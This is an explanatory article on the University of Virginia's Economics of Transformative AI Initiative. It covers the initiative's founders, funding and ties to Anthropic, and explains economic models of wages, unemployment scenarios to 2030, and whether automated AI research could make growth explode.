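# EconTAI: The Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia

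## What EconTAI is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) is a research group at the University of Virginia (UVA) in Charlottesville. The economist Anton Korinek launched it in August 2025 with two UVA colleagues, Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood. Its members study what would happen to economic growth, wages and public policy if artificial intelligence matched or exceeded people at most work.

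Most of that subject lies in the future. Meredith Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, quotes Korinek as aiming at "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". In the same interview he conceded that AI does not yet show up in the figures for growth, productivity or unemployment. The group therefore has little data on its main question, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions about future AI.

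### Terms and research agenda

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Because transformative AI is defined by its economic effects, a system well short of AGI might qualify, and AGI that firms were slow to adopt might not, at least for a while.

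*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025; summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) counts AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it normally grows by 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. Output from the same inputs would double in about 14 years at 5% growth, compared with about 70 years at 1%.

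Other thresholds are much higher. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), an earlier draft of the agenda, mentions a threshold of 30% annual growth in total output, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. So two economists can agree that transformative AI is coming and have very different growth rates in mind.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. It is about 60% in the United States, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts its projections from that figure. Workers' total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If output doubled while the share fell from 60% to 40%, workers as a group would earn a third more.

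Economists in this field often use a task model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. The effect on wages depends largely on which tasks remain, how much the economy needs them and how soon machines can do those too. Counting tasks is difficult, though. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a definition under which AI can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object in the 2024 draft that the list of human tasks keeps changing, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800.

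The 2025 agenda sorts the open questions into nine "Grand Challenges". They concern growth, innovation, income distribution, who holds decision-making power, geoeconomics, information quality, AI safety, well-being and transition dynamics. Geoeconomics is the use of trade, investment and sanctions for a country's political ends. Transition dynamics covers the path from today's economy to a transformed one, including crises such as sudden mass unemployment.

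Some of the questions are ordinary economics at an unusual scale. Wladawsky-Berger's list includes how to detect the first signs of a growth explosion and whether one AI system will dominate the industry. Economists seldom take on some of the others, such as whether work should keep its present importance in society once machines can do essentially all of it. The agenda mostly leaves the answers to later research. In the 2024 draft, the three economists also listed things to watch in the meantime, including the computing power and energy that AI uses, wages in the most exposed occupations, and long-term interest rates, which may move when investors expect faster growth.

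The agenda predates EconTAI, and economists outside UVA helped write it. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which funded the 2024 draft, and Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto. Halperin was a research assistant on that draft before he joined UVA. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, released the agenda as a working paper in 2025, and the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2026.

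### Founding and staff

Korinek earned his doctorate at Columbia University under Joseph Stiglitz, and the two still work together, he says in Columbia's *Alumni Spotlight*. He spent his early career studying financial crises. Cole recounts that Korinek decided to move to the economics of AI in 2015, when he was watching AI improve rapidly and had just become a father. He warned his future colleagues at UVA about the change before he joined them.

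UVA announced the initiative when TIME put Korinek on its 2025 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. In *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People*, the university credited its College and Graduate School of Arts & Sciences with supporting the launch and called EconTAI "the first dedicated research center" for studying an economy with AI that may match or exceed human intelligence. Korinek described it more plainly to Columbia as "a research group I recently founded".

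The University of Virginia first planned to hire one person for EconTAI. Its mid-2025 job advertisement, *Manager or Associate Director for Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI)*, sought either a manager for 20 hours a week or, if the candidate had research qualifications, a full-time associate director. Another version, *Manager, Economics of Transformative AI Initiative*, offered only the part-time post, at $30,000 to $40,000 a year.

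Korinek's two partners are Halperin and Lockwood. Halperin is a macroeconomist. According to the University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin* page, he is an assistant professor with a doctorate from MIT who studies monetary policy and AI's implications for growth, and he spent a year at Brynjolfsson's lab before coming to Virginia. Lockwood is a professor who studies public finance, social insurance, ageing and the economics of AI, especially AI safety.

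Korinek's title has changed since the launch. The University of Richmond's earlier profile, *More About Anton Korinek*, lists him as Faculty Director, but by September 2026 Cole was calling him Faculty Co-Director. Lockwood is the other co-director, according to his profile from TIAA, a pension provider that gave him its Samuelson Award in 2019.

### Money

When UVA announced EconTAI, it named only the College of Arts & Sciences as a backer and gave no figure for the support. UVA warned applicants in the job advertisement that the post was "restricted" and that its continuation would depend on funding.

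A larger published sum went to Korinek's research before the initiative existed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, lists a recommended grant of $109,564 on its page *University of Virginia* (2025), with the stated purpose of supporting Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI. The page is dated 1 February 2025, six months before the launch, so this was not a grant to EconTAI, although the subject is the same.

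An older biography, Coursalytics' *Anton Korinek*, lists his fellowships and awards from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the Hewlett Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. These too were for Korinek's own research, which then covered international finance as well as AI.

### Workshops and the NBER volume

Much of the discussion EconTAI now carries on began at meetings that other institutions hosted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank participants in a March 2024 workshop at Asilomar for suggestions that went into the draft agenda, but do not name the organisers. Korinek organised a conference in San Francisco and spoke there on the economics of transformative AI. Interviewed on his way home for UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), he said that participants came from the leading AI companies and included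 the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In September 2025, a few weeks after the UVA launch, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek led an NBER conference at Stanford. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* records that Brynjolfsson read the conference authors an instruction to suspend disbelief, "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists", and work out what would follow in their own field. He meant the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in 2024: millions of systems that equal or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

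That premise is far stronger than the agenda's threshold for productivity growth. The papers explore what such AI would do to the economy if it arrived, so they are not evidence that it will. The editors acknowledge "significant uncertainty" over its timing and feasibility.

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), dated 4 September 2026, collects the results in sixteen papers, with comments by discussants. The papers start from the same premise but reach different conclusions. Ben Jones finds that physical experiments, regulators and slow adoption would still hold innovation back. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig suggest that AI could extract the local knowledge that markets depend on and so make central planning more efficient than markets. Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet worry that if AI passes on every finding immediately, nobody will earn much by producing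 new ones, and the stock of reliable information may shrink.

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre study present-day workers instead. They find that many people in highly exposed jobs are well placed to adapt, but that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are not. Korinek and Lockwood contribute a chapter on taxation. NBER rules forbid policy recommendations, so the chapters on policy offer only frameworks. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support the NBER programme behind the conference and the volume.

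EconTAI's own events are more local. Cole reports that it organises scenario-planning workshops across UVA, in which faculty and students from every field consider how rapid advances in AI would affect their subject. Korinek hopes that specialists will apply knowledge that economists lack.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Korinek reached a much larger audience with a statement of a few sentences that he organised with Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* summarises its argument: AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, so economists, policymakers and technology leaders should start work now on the incentives, guardrails and institutions this would require.

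The release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports more than 200 first signatories and sixteen Nobel laureates. Reuters counted fifteen laureates in *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), published by BNN Bloomberg. Daron Acemoglu, Ben Bernanke, Paul Krugman and Stiglitz were among them. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the total was close to 2,000 two days later, and the signatories ranged from Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right and included former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo.

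People who disagree about a great deal could sign because the text uses "may" and "could" and leaves the remedies open. The comments in the Stanford release already differ. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI so that it benefits workers, which is a demand about what companies build. Korinek is concerned about speed. He says societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, and may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The signatures are good evidence that many prominent economists think preparation is worthwhile, but an economist could sign while thinking the transformation improbable, so they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

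### Guides to AI for economists

Korinek also writes about how economists should use AI in their own work. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he describes this as half of his research, with the other half on AI's economic effects. His two best-known guides are practical manuals.

"Generative AI for Economic Research" (2023) groups dozens of uses for chatbots into six areas: ideas and feedback, writing, background research, data analysis, coding and mathematical derivations. Korinek grades the uses from experimental to highly useful and warns that the models can produce convincing but false statements. The tasks are small enough for an economist to hand over and check one at a time.

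"AI Agents for Economic Research" (2025) covers larger tasks. In it, Korinek shows economists with no programming experience how to build agents, which are programs that plan a job, use tools and carry out several steps by themselves. These agents can review literature, fetch data, and write and debug statistical code. They save more labour, but they also change the problem of checking, because an early error can pass through all the later steps before anyone looks.

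His own use of AI has changed in the same way. He told Columbia University that AI tools were once useful mainly for editing and rephrasing, but that he now uses them to draft sections of papers, generate code and try out alternative models, "almost like co-authors" under human supervision. He expects human researchers' advantage to shift towards choosing problems, interpreting results and exercising judgement. When Cole interviewed him, he had his AI agent make the introduction.

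### Ties to Anthropic and other institutions

Korinek has held several outside posts, some at the same time. A 2024 biography, JVI's *Anton Korinek*, lists him as Economics of AI Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute on AI policy. That year's draft agenda lists GovAI as his second affiliation. He also served on an expert panel that reported to the G7 governments on AI and economic policy.

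The same biography lists Korinek as a Nonresident Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He was already publishing there in 2023, when *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) argued that language models would raise both workers' productivity and the pace of innovation. UVA's 2025 announcement still called him a Brookings fellow, but Brookings now lists him on that paper as a former fellow. He has also been a visiting scholar at the International Monetary Fund, according to the University of Richmond, and Brookings' *Anton Korinek* lists him as a consultant to the fund's Independent Evaluation Office.

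The tie to Anthropic is the closest, and it grew closer after the launch. In June 2025 the company named one of EconTAI's two directors to its new Economic Advisory Council, a group of ten economic thinkers. He described the job in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) as giving research guidance and commenting on the company's assessments of its own economic impact. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was on leave from UVA to work for Anthropic as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. He still co-directs EconTAI while leading research at a company that sells AI.

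Such a company has an interest in what he concludes. Korinek told Cole that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within as little as three years, and an AI company might want investors to hear that. It has less reason to welcome a forecast of mass unemployment, which makes taxes and regulation more likely. This doesn't show that the post has altered any result, but it is a reason to check when and for whom Korinek wrote each paper.

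*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, not of EconTAI. In it, Korinek and colleagues say that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's, and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. They also thank about twenty economists, including Acemoglu, for comments on an earlier version. EconTAI also has a co-director, Lockwood, whose main post is at the university.

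## Wages and jobs when machines can do most work

Automation pushes wages down by taking over tasks from workers, who then compete for fewer of them. It also pushes wages up, because it makes the economy richer and so raises the value of the tasks that still need a person. Korinek studied the balance between these two effects for several years before he launched EconTAI, and he developed his latest model of it while working at Anthropic.

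### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break human work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, although people find it easy. People can do all of the tasks, but machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computation. That limit rises exponentially, as computing power has for decades.

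The tasks combine into total output Y through this production function:

Y = A · [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of task i in production, Φ(i) is the share of tasks no more complex than i, and A is productivity. y(i) is capital plus labour for tasks below the limit and labour alone for the rest. The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Korinek and Suh keep it below one, so more of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another, and whatever is scarce has a high price.

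Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). People then do only the tasks that machines cannot, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Below that ratio, there are more workers than those tasks need, so some do tasks that machines can also do. Every worker then earns A, the same as a unit of capital.

A small example shows the race, using the σ of 0.5 from Korinek and Suh's simulations. With one unit of labour, output Y is A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²], and the wage is Y²(1 − Φ)²/A. Korinek and Suh start with A at 0.5, capital K at 4.6 and Φ at 60.8%, which gives a labour share of about two-thirds. The other rows use the same formulas with different values.

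| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 75% | 4.6 | 2.71 | 0.92 | 34% |
| 75% | 6.5 | 3.35 | 1.41 | 42% |
| 75% | 9.2 | 4.04 | 2.04 | 51% |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5.10 | 0.50 | 10% |

If machines advance to 75% of tasks and nobody builds more capital, output rises by about a quarter and the wage falls by about a third. Capital has to grow by roughly 40% to keep the wage where it was. If capital doubles, the wage rises by nearly half. Once machines can do 100% of tasks, more capital no longer raises the wage, because it did so by making human-only tasks scarce relative to everything else, and no such tasks remain. The wage is then 0.50 however much people save.

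Wages therefore depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If the brain's finite computing power sets such a limit, machines will eventually exceed it and wages will collapse. If there is no limit, wages depend on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run: a yield of 50%, less 10% for depreciation and 4% for impatience, divided by 2 because households prefer steady consumption. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. Wage growth peaks at 18% when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and falls to 6% when they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18% a year, wages collapse.

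Korinek and Suh write in the full paper that wages can rise forever if the distribution of tasks has a thick enough tail of hard ones, and in the NBER abstract that they can do so if automation is slow enough. These are equivalent conditions, because with a thicker tail a given advance in computing automates fewer of the remaining tasks.

### Four scenarios and their dates

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year without end, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. Korinek and Suh took the dates for the two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

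The baseline AGI scenario reaches full automation after 20 years, or about 2044 counting from publication. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation to nearly two-thirds below their starting level. Output growth settles at 18% a year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, to about 2029, and wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of rapid automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages also collapse, but start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

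The 18% is the result of assuming that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output every year and is never limited by a shortage of other inputs, so it isn't a forecast. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, capital can't grow fast enough to keep pace with automation. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automating research has the opposite effect, because it raises productivity (A), which lifts wages even after they have collapsed.

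They also test a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the baseline scenario, it has to step in from year 14. Wages then keep growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

A common objection is that technology has always created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. If they are right, machines that can do all the old tasks can also do the new jobs. But Korinek and Suh assume that new jobs only recombine old tasks, and do not test it.

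### Jobs that stay human, and income without work

The single household in this model owns all the capital, so it can grow richer while wages collapse. Most working-age people, however, live mainly on their wages. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask what would happen to these people, and whether some jobs would survive simply because customers want a human to do them.

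Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people prefer to have done by humans, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs last only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine has an equal or better record, and have enough income to pay for human services. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that all three conditions will hold. A robot priest could make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human, and biased human judges may become hard to defend if an artificial judge is fairer. People who have lost their wages would also need income from another source before they could employ each other.

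Korinek and Juelfs worry that jobs would stop paying enough to live on, because a machine could do the work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. They do not predict that jobs would run out. Wages could take a long time to fall below the cost of living. If replacing a worker in the job that is most expensive to automate costs $1 billion at first, and the cost halves every two years, it takes about 40 years to fall to $1,000.

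If wages fall that far, Korinek and Juelfs would phase work out, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, since they gain most from leisure. Many welfare systems do the opposite and make people with low productivity work for their benefits. People would live on income from widely owned capital or on a basic income with no work requirement. Anyone who valued the structure or purpose of a job could still work. The state would have a reason to encourage work only if work had benefits that workers overlook or that go to others, such as political stability, and they suspect that society could find better ways to provide those. All this assumes a planner who can design institutions from scratch, so it doesn't show that people would actually receive the income.

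### Restrepo's higher wages

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a more cheerful result about wages. His chapter for the NBER volume, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), assumes that machines can eventually do any work with enough computing power, or compute, and that compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy and advancing science, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth stalls without more of it. Other work, perhaps crafts, hospitality or judging court cases, is "supplementary", because the economy can keep growing without more of it.

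In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, and output grows in proportion to compute. A worker's wage then equals the value of the compute she saves. If the hardest task she can do would take four units of compute to copy, she earns what four units can produce. Work that isn't automated pays less than it would cost to copy, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

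Restrepo concludes that average wages end up higher than before AGI, but they level off while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls to zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers could eventually perform 10^54. Several billion brains together perform less than 10^28, a negligible fraction of the total.

In both models, the wage depends on the cost of replacing the worker with a machine. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at every task machines can do, so a worker is worth one unit of capital. Restrepo lets the compute requirement vary by task, so people can specialise in work that takes a lot of compute to replicate.

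In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is the same as the wage with no machines. Abundant capital raises wages in between, and the collapse is a fall from that higher level. Workers could therefore take a large pay cut and still earn more than they would without machines.

The models also differ on nostalgic jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising if society reserves enough tasks for people. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for even a therapist's human touch, which limits what any such job can pay. Who is right depends on how strongly people prefer to have other people do these jobs, and there is little evidence on that yet.

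### Three scenarios for 2030

These models describe where the economy ends up, and in them everyone who wants a job has one. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues look at the years to 2030 and allow for unemployment. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios.

The analysis divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and those in other jobs, such as electricians, whom AI does not directly affect. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can contribute to 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so it plays a part in 12% of all work. It does three-quarters of that work alone and helps a person with the rest. One new human task appears for every four that AI automates.

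Employers then need fewer cognitive workers. If pay in these occupations fell at once, everyone could keep a job, but Korinek and colleagues assume that pay closes only half the gap each year, so firms lay people off. Many of those workers have to look for jobs in the other group. Searching outside one's own group is normally 17% as effective as searching within it, but the assumed figure falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. Growing occupations also need time to advertise jobs. Unemployment rises by the number of people who have lost cognitive jobs and not yet found others.

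| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
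| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but that figure depends heavily on how fast wages are assumed to adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% below the no-AI path. If wages took about seven years to make half the adjustment, unemployment would reach 24% and wages would end up slightly above that path.

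As in the 2024 model, wages depend on capital. In the main version by Korinek and colleagues, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 10% above the no-AI path. If the supply of capital responds a third as strongly as they assume, the average wage ends up 9% below that path.

They also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 on six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median estimates were that people would use AI for 40% of what it can do, and that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

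Using the respondents' answers, the model produces a median GDP gain of 8.6% and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. But respondents were not asked to forecast either figure. Only 3,259 answered all the questions needed for the calculation, and Korinek and colleagues took the other parameters, including the number of new tasks, from their own substantial scenario.

### Who loses if total pay holds up

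The economist Alex Tabarrok draws a hopeful lesson from the extreme scenario. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses a piece of arithmetic that Korinek and colleagues also point out. Set GDP without AI at 1, so that workers receive 0.60. In the extreme scenario GDP is 1.324 and workers receive 45.2% of it:

0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60

Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

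Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, counting the unemployed at zero, while pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would cost about 9% of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Individual losses could be worse than the averages suggest. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but in studies of past layoffs, displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10% to 20%. The model also does not show who owns the capital, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the workers who lose pay would recover some of it as shareholders.

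Tabarrok thinks the adjustment would be easier than this implies. A retiring accountant does not need to retrain, and a young person can choose nursing over accounting. He concedes that this won't help much by 2030. Governments have also paid out large sums quickly before, as when US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020. When he ran the model over a ten-year horizon, only the modest scenario required any net transfer to workers as a whole.

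That extension is shaky. Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Over ten years, workers outside cognitive jobs would get the large raises only if robots still couldn't do their work.

Total pay can also fall within their range of assumptions. In one case, they combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's rates of automation, job search and new tasks, and assume that capital responds slowly. GDP is 7.2% higher than it would be without AI, but labour income falls by 4.3% of that no-AI GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. So Tabarrok's arithmetic holds for an AI that makes work far more productive, but a mediocre AI that still replaces people could leave workers as a whole worse off.

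### What US data show so far

The clearest measurements so far are of AI use. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys showing that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025. They estimate that, as of mid-2026, AI reaches 14% of the economy's tasks and people use it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work.

Effects on jobs are harder to establish. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues described them as "relatively muted" in the economy-wide data and called the evidence on starting pay in the most exposed occupations mixed. Even a clear fall in office employment would not establish AI's effect, because their scenarios measure that effect against an economy without AI, which nobody can observe. Employers may also stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

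Figures that show little change do not rule out any of the three scenarios, because all three start from the same mid-2026 readings and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Even the substantial scenario adds less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate by 2030, an increase that an ordinary recession could easily hide.

The data fit the aggressive scenario of 2024 less well. If the scenario is dated from its publication, machines should have been able to do half of the remaining human tasks by September 2026. Actual use is far below that. This is stronger evidence about adoption than about what AI can do, because Korinek and Suh assume that firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it. The later model allows for slow adoption, but it requires an estimate of how quickly displaced office workers find other kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues cannot estimate that precisely,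 because AI has not yet displaced enough people.

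## Whether automated research would make growth explode

The wage models take the pace of automation as given. But AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, and then the pace of automation would depend partly on AI itself. EconTAI's boldest claims about growth rest on that possibility.

Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. An economy that grows by a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 20 years, and economists call the end point a singularity. The tenth doubling would take about a week and the fifteenth about five hours, so no real economy could follow this path to its end. A forecast of a singularity is better read as saying that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

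### Automating production

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory. It predates EconTAI, but Korinek listed the initiative as an affiliation in the September 2025 revision. Trammell and Korinek treat the automation of production and of research separately because they have different effects.

Today machines need workers, and the supply of workers doesn't grow along with output. If everyone already has good tools, another machine adds little. Full automation removes that limit. In the simplest case, output is

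Y = AK + BL

where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed, the stock of machines grows exponentially, and quickly unless A is very low or people save almost nothing. If research raises A, the growth rate itself keeps rising, although output stays finite at every date. Workers still produce BL, but that becomes a negligible part of the total and the labour share falls towards zero.

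A common objection is that natural resources would run out first. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%. If it stays at 5%, scarce resources would keep growth from accelerating, but growth would still be very fast. With capital earning 33% of income, as now, productivity growth of 1% a year supports output growth of about 1.5% with a fixed workforce. With capital earning 95%, it supports output growth of 20%. The assumption that the resource share stays constant is the weak point. If machines can't substitute for energy or minerals well enough, that share will rise, and growth will eventually slow to the rate at which people find ways to use resources better.

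The effect on wages is ambiguous because output rises sharply while labour's share of it falls sharply, and the average wage depends on the product of the two. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once enough capital has accumulated. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though some may lose.

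Workers could still become poorer for two reasons. Land and minerals could become scarce relative to everything else, which would reduce how much an additional worker can produce. Owners may also build robots instead of equipment for workers once robots are more profitable, leaving workers with less to work with. In the model, wages fall towards zero if robots are perfect substitutes for people and resources are limited, but rise rapidly if robots are good but imperfect substitutes and resources aren't a constraint. Trammell and Korinek think economists can say little today about which case is closer to the truth.

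### Automating research

Research has diminishing returns, meaning each advance takes more effort than the last. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that, across the whole economy, 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about a third of 1%.

Suppose AI does all the research but people are still needed in production. A 1% rise in productivity raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more computers doing research. Those computers raise productivity by another third of 1%, the next round adds a ninth of 1%, and so on. Together with the initial 1%, these gains add up to 1.5%. Automated research therefore increases long-run growth by half but does not make it explode.

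The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months. They assume that AI software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. With Restrepo's upper estimate of 10^18, the same chips would run about 10,000 virtual researchers.

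The estimate of a third may also be too low for AI. The average ability of researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best model. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu adjust for this fall in ability and put the figure at three-fifths. That is still below one, so each round would still be smaller than the last.

Research returns look much better in computing. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months while the industry's research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast, which suggests that 1% more effort yields about 5% more efficiency. In AI software, 1% more effort also seems to yield more than a 1% improvement. If research on computing alone determined how fast AI could do research, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last.

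Other limits could still hold growth back. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are. AI may need data that only a larger real economy can generate. Companies invest in a new product partly for the profits they earn before a competitor overtakes them, so very fast innovation would shorten that period and weaken their incentive to invest.

### The condition for an explosion

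Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in one model. Korinek is one of the four economists, and he did his part at UVA before he went on leave to Anthropic. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model has ordinary production and three kinds of research: on AI software, on computer hardware and on technology in general. Growth explodes if

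f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in production, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in general research. Each β measures how quickly returns to one kind of research diminish, so a high β means progress soon gets harder. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1 − α.

When the effective AI workforce grows by 1%, research effort on software rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually improves by f_S/β_S per cent. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI workers, so the AI workforce grows by a further f_S/β_S per cent. Better hardware works in the same way. The software and hardware terms in the condition make up the technological feedback loop.

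In the economic feedback loop, AI does more of the work in production, which raises output and funds more chips. The term f_Y represents this effect. Advances in general technology also raise output, and the term for that effect includes the labour share because higher productivity leads people to build more capital, which raises output further. With a labour share of 60%, each 1% increase in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7%. If all four terms together exceed one, a 1% larger AI workforce leads to a further increase of more than 1%, so each round of growth is bigger than the last.

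Davidson and colleagues use β_S ≈ 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1. With a labour share of about 60%, their condition gives these thresholds:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Strength of the loops at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| General research only | 0.5 | No explosion even at 100% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, exactly at the edge |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
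| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5 | 13% |

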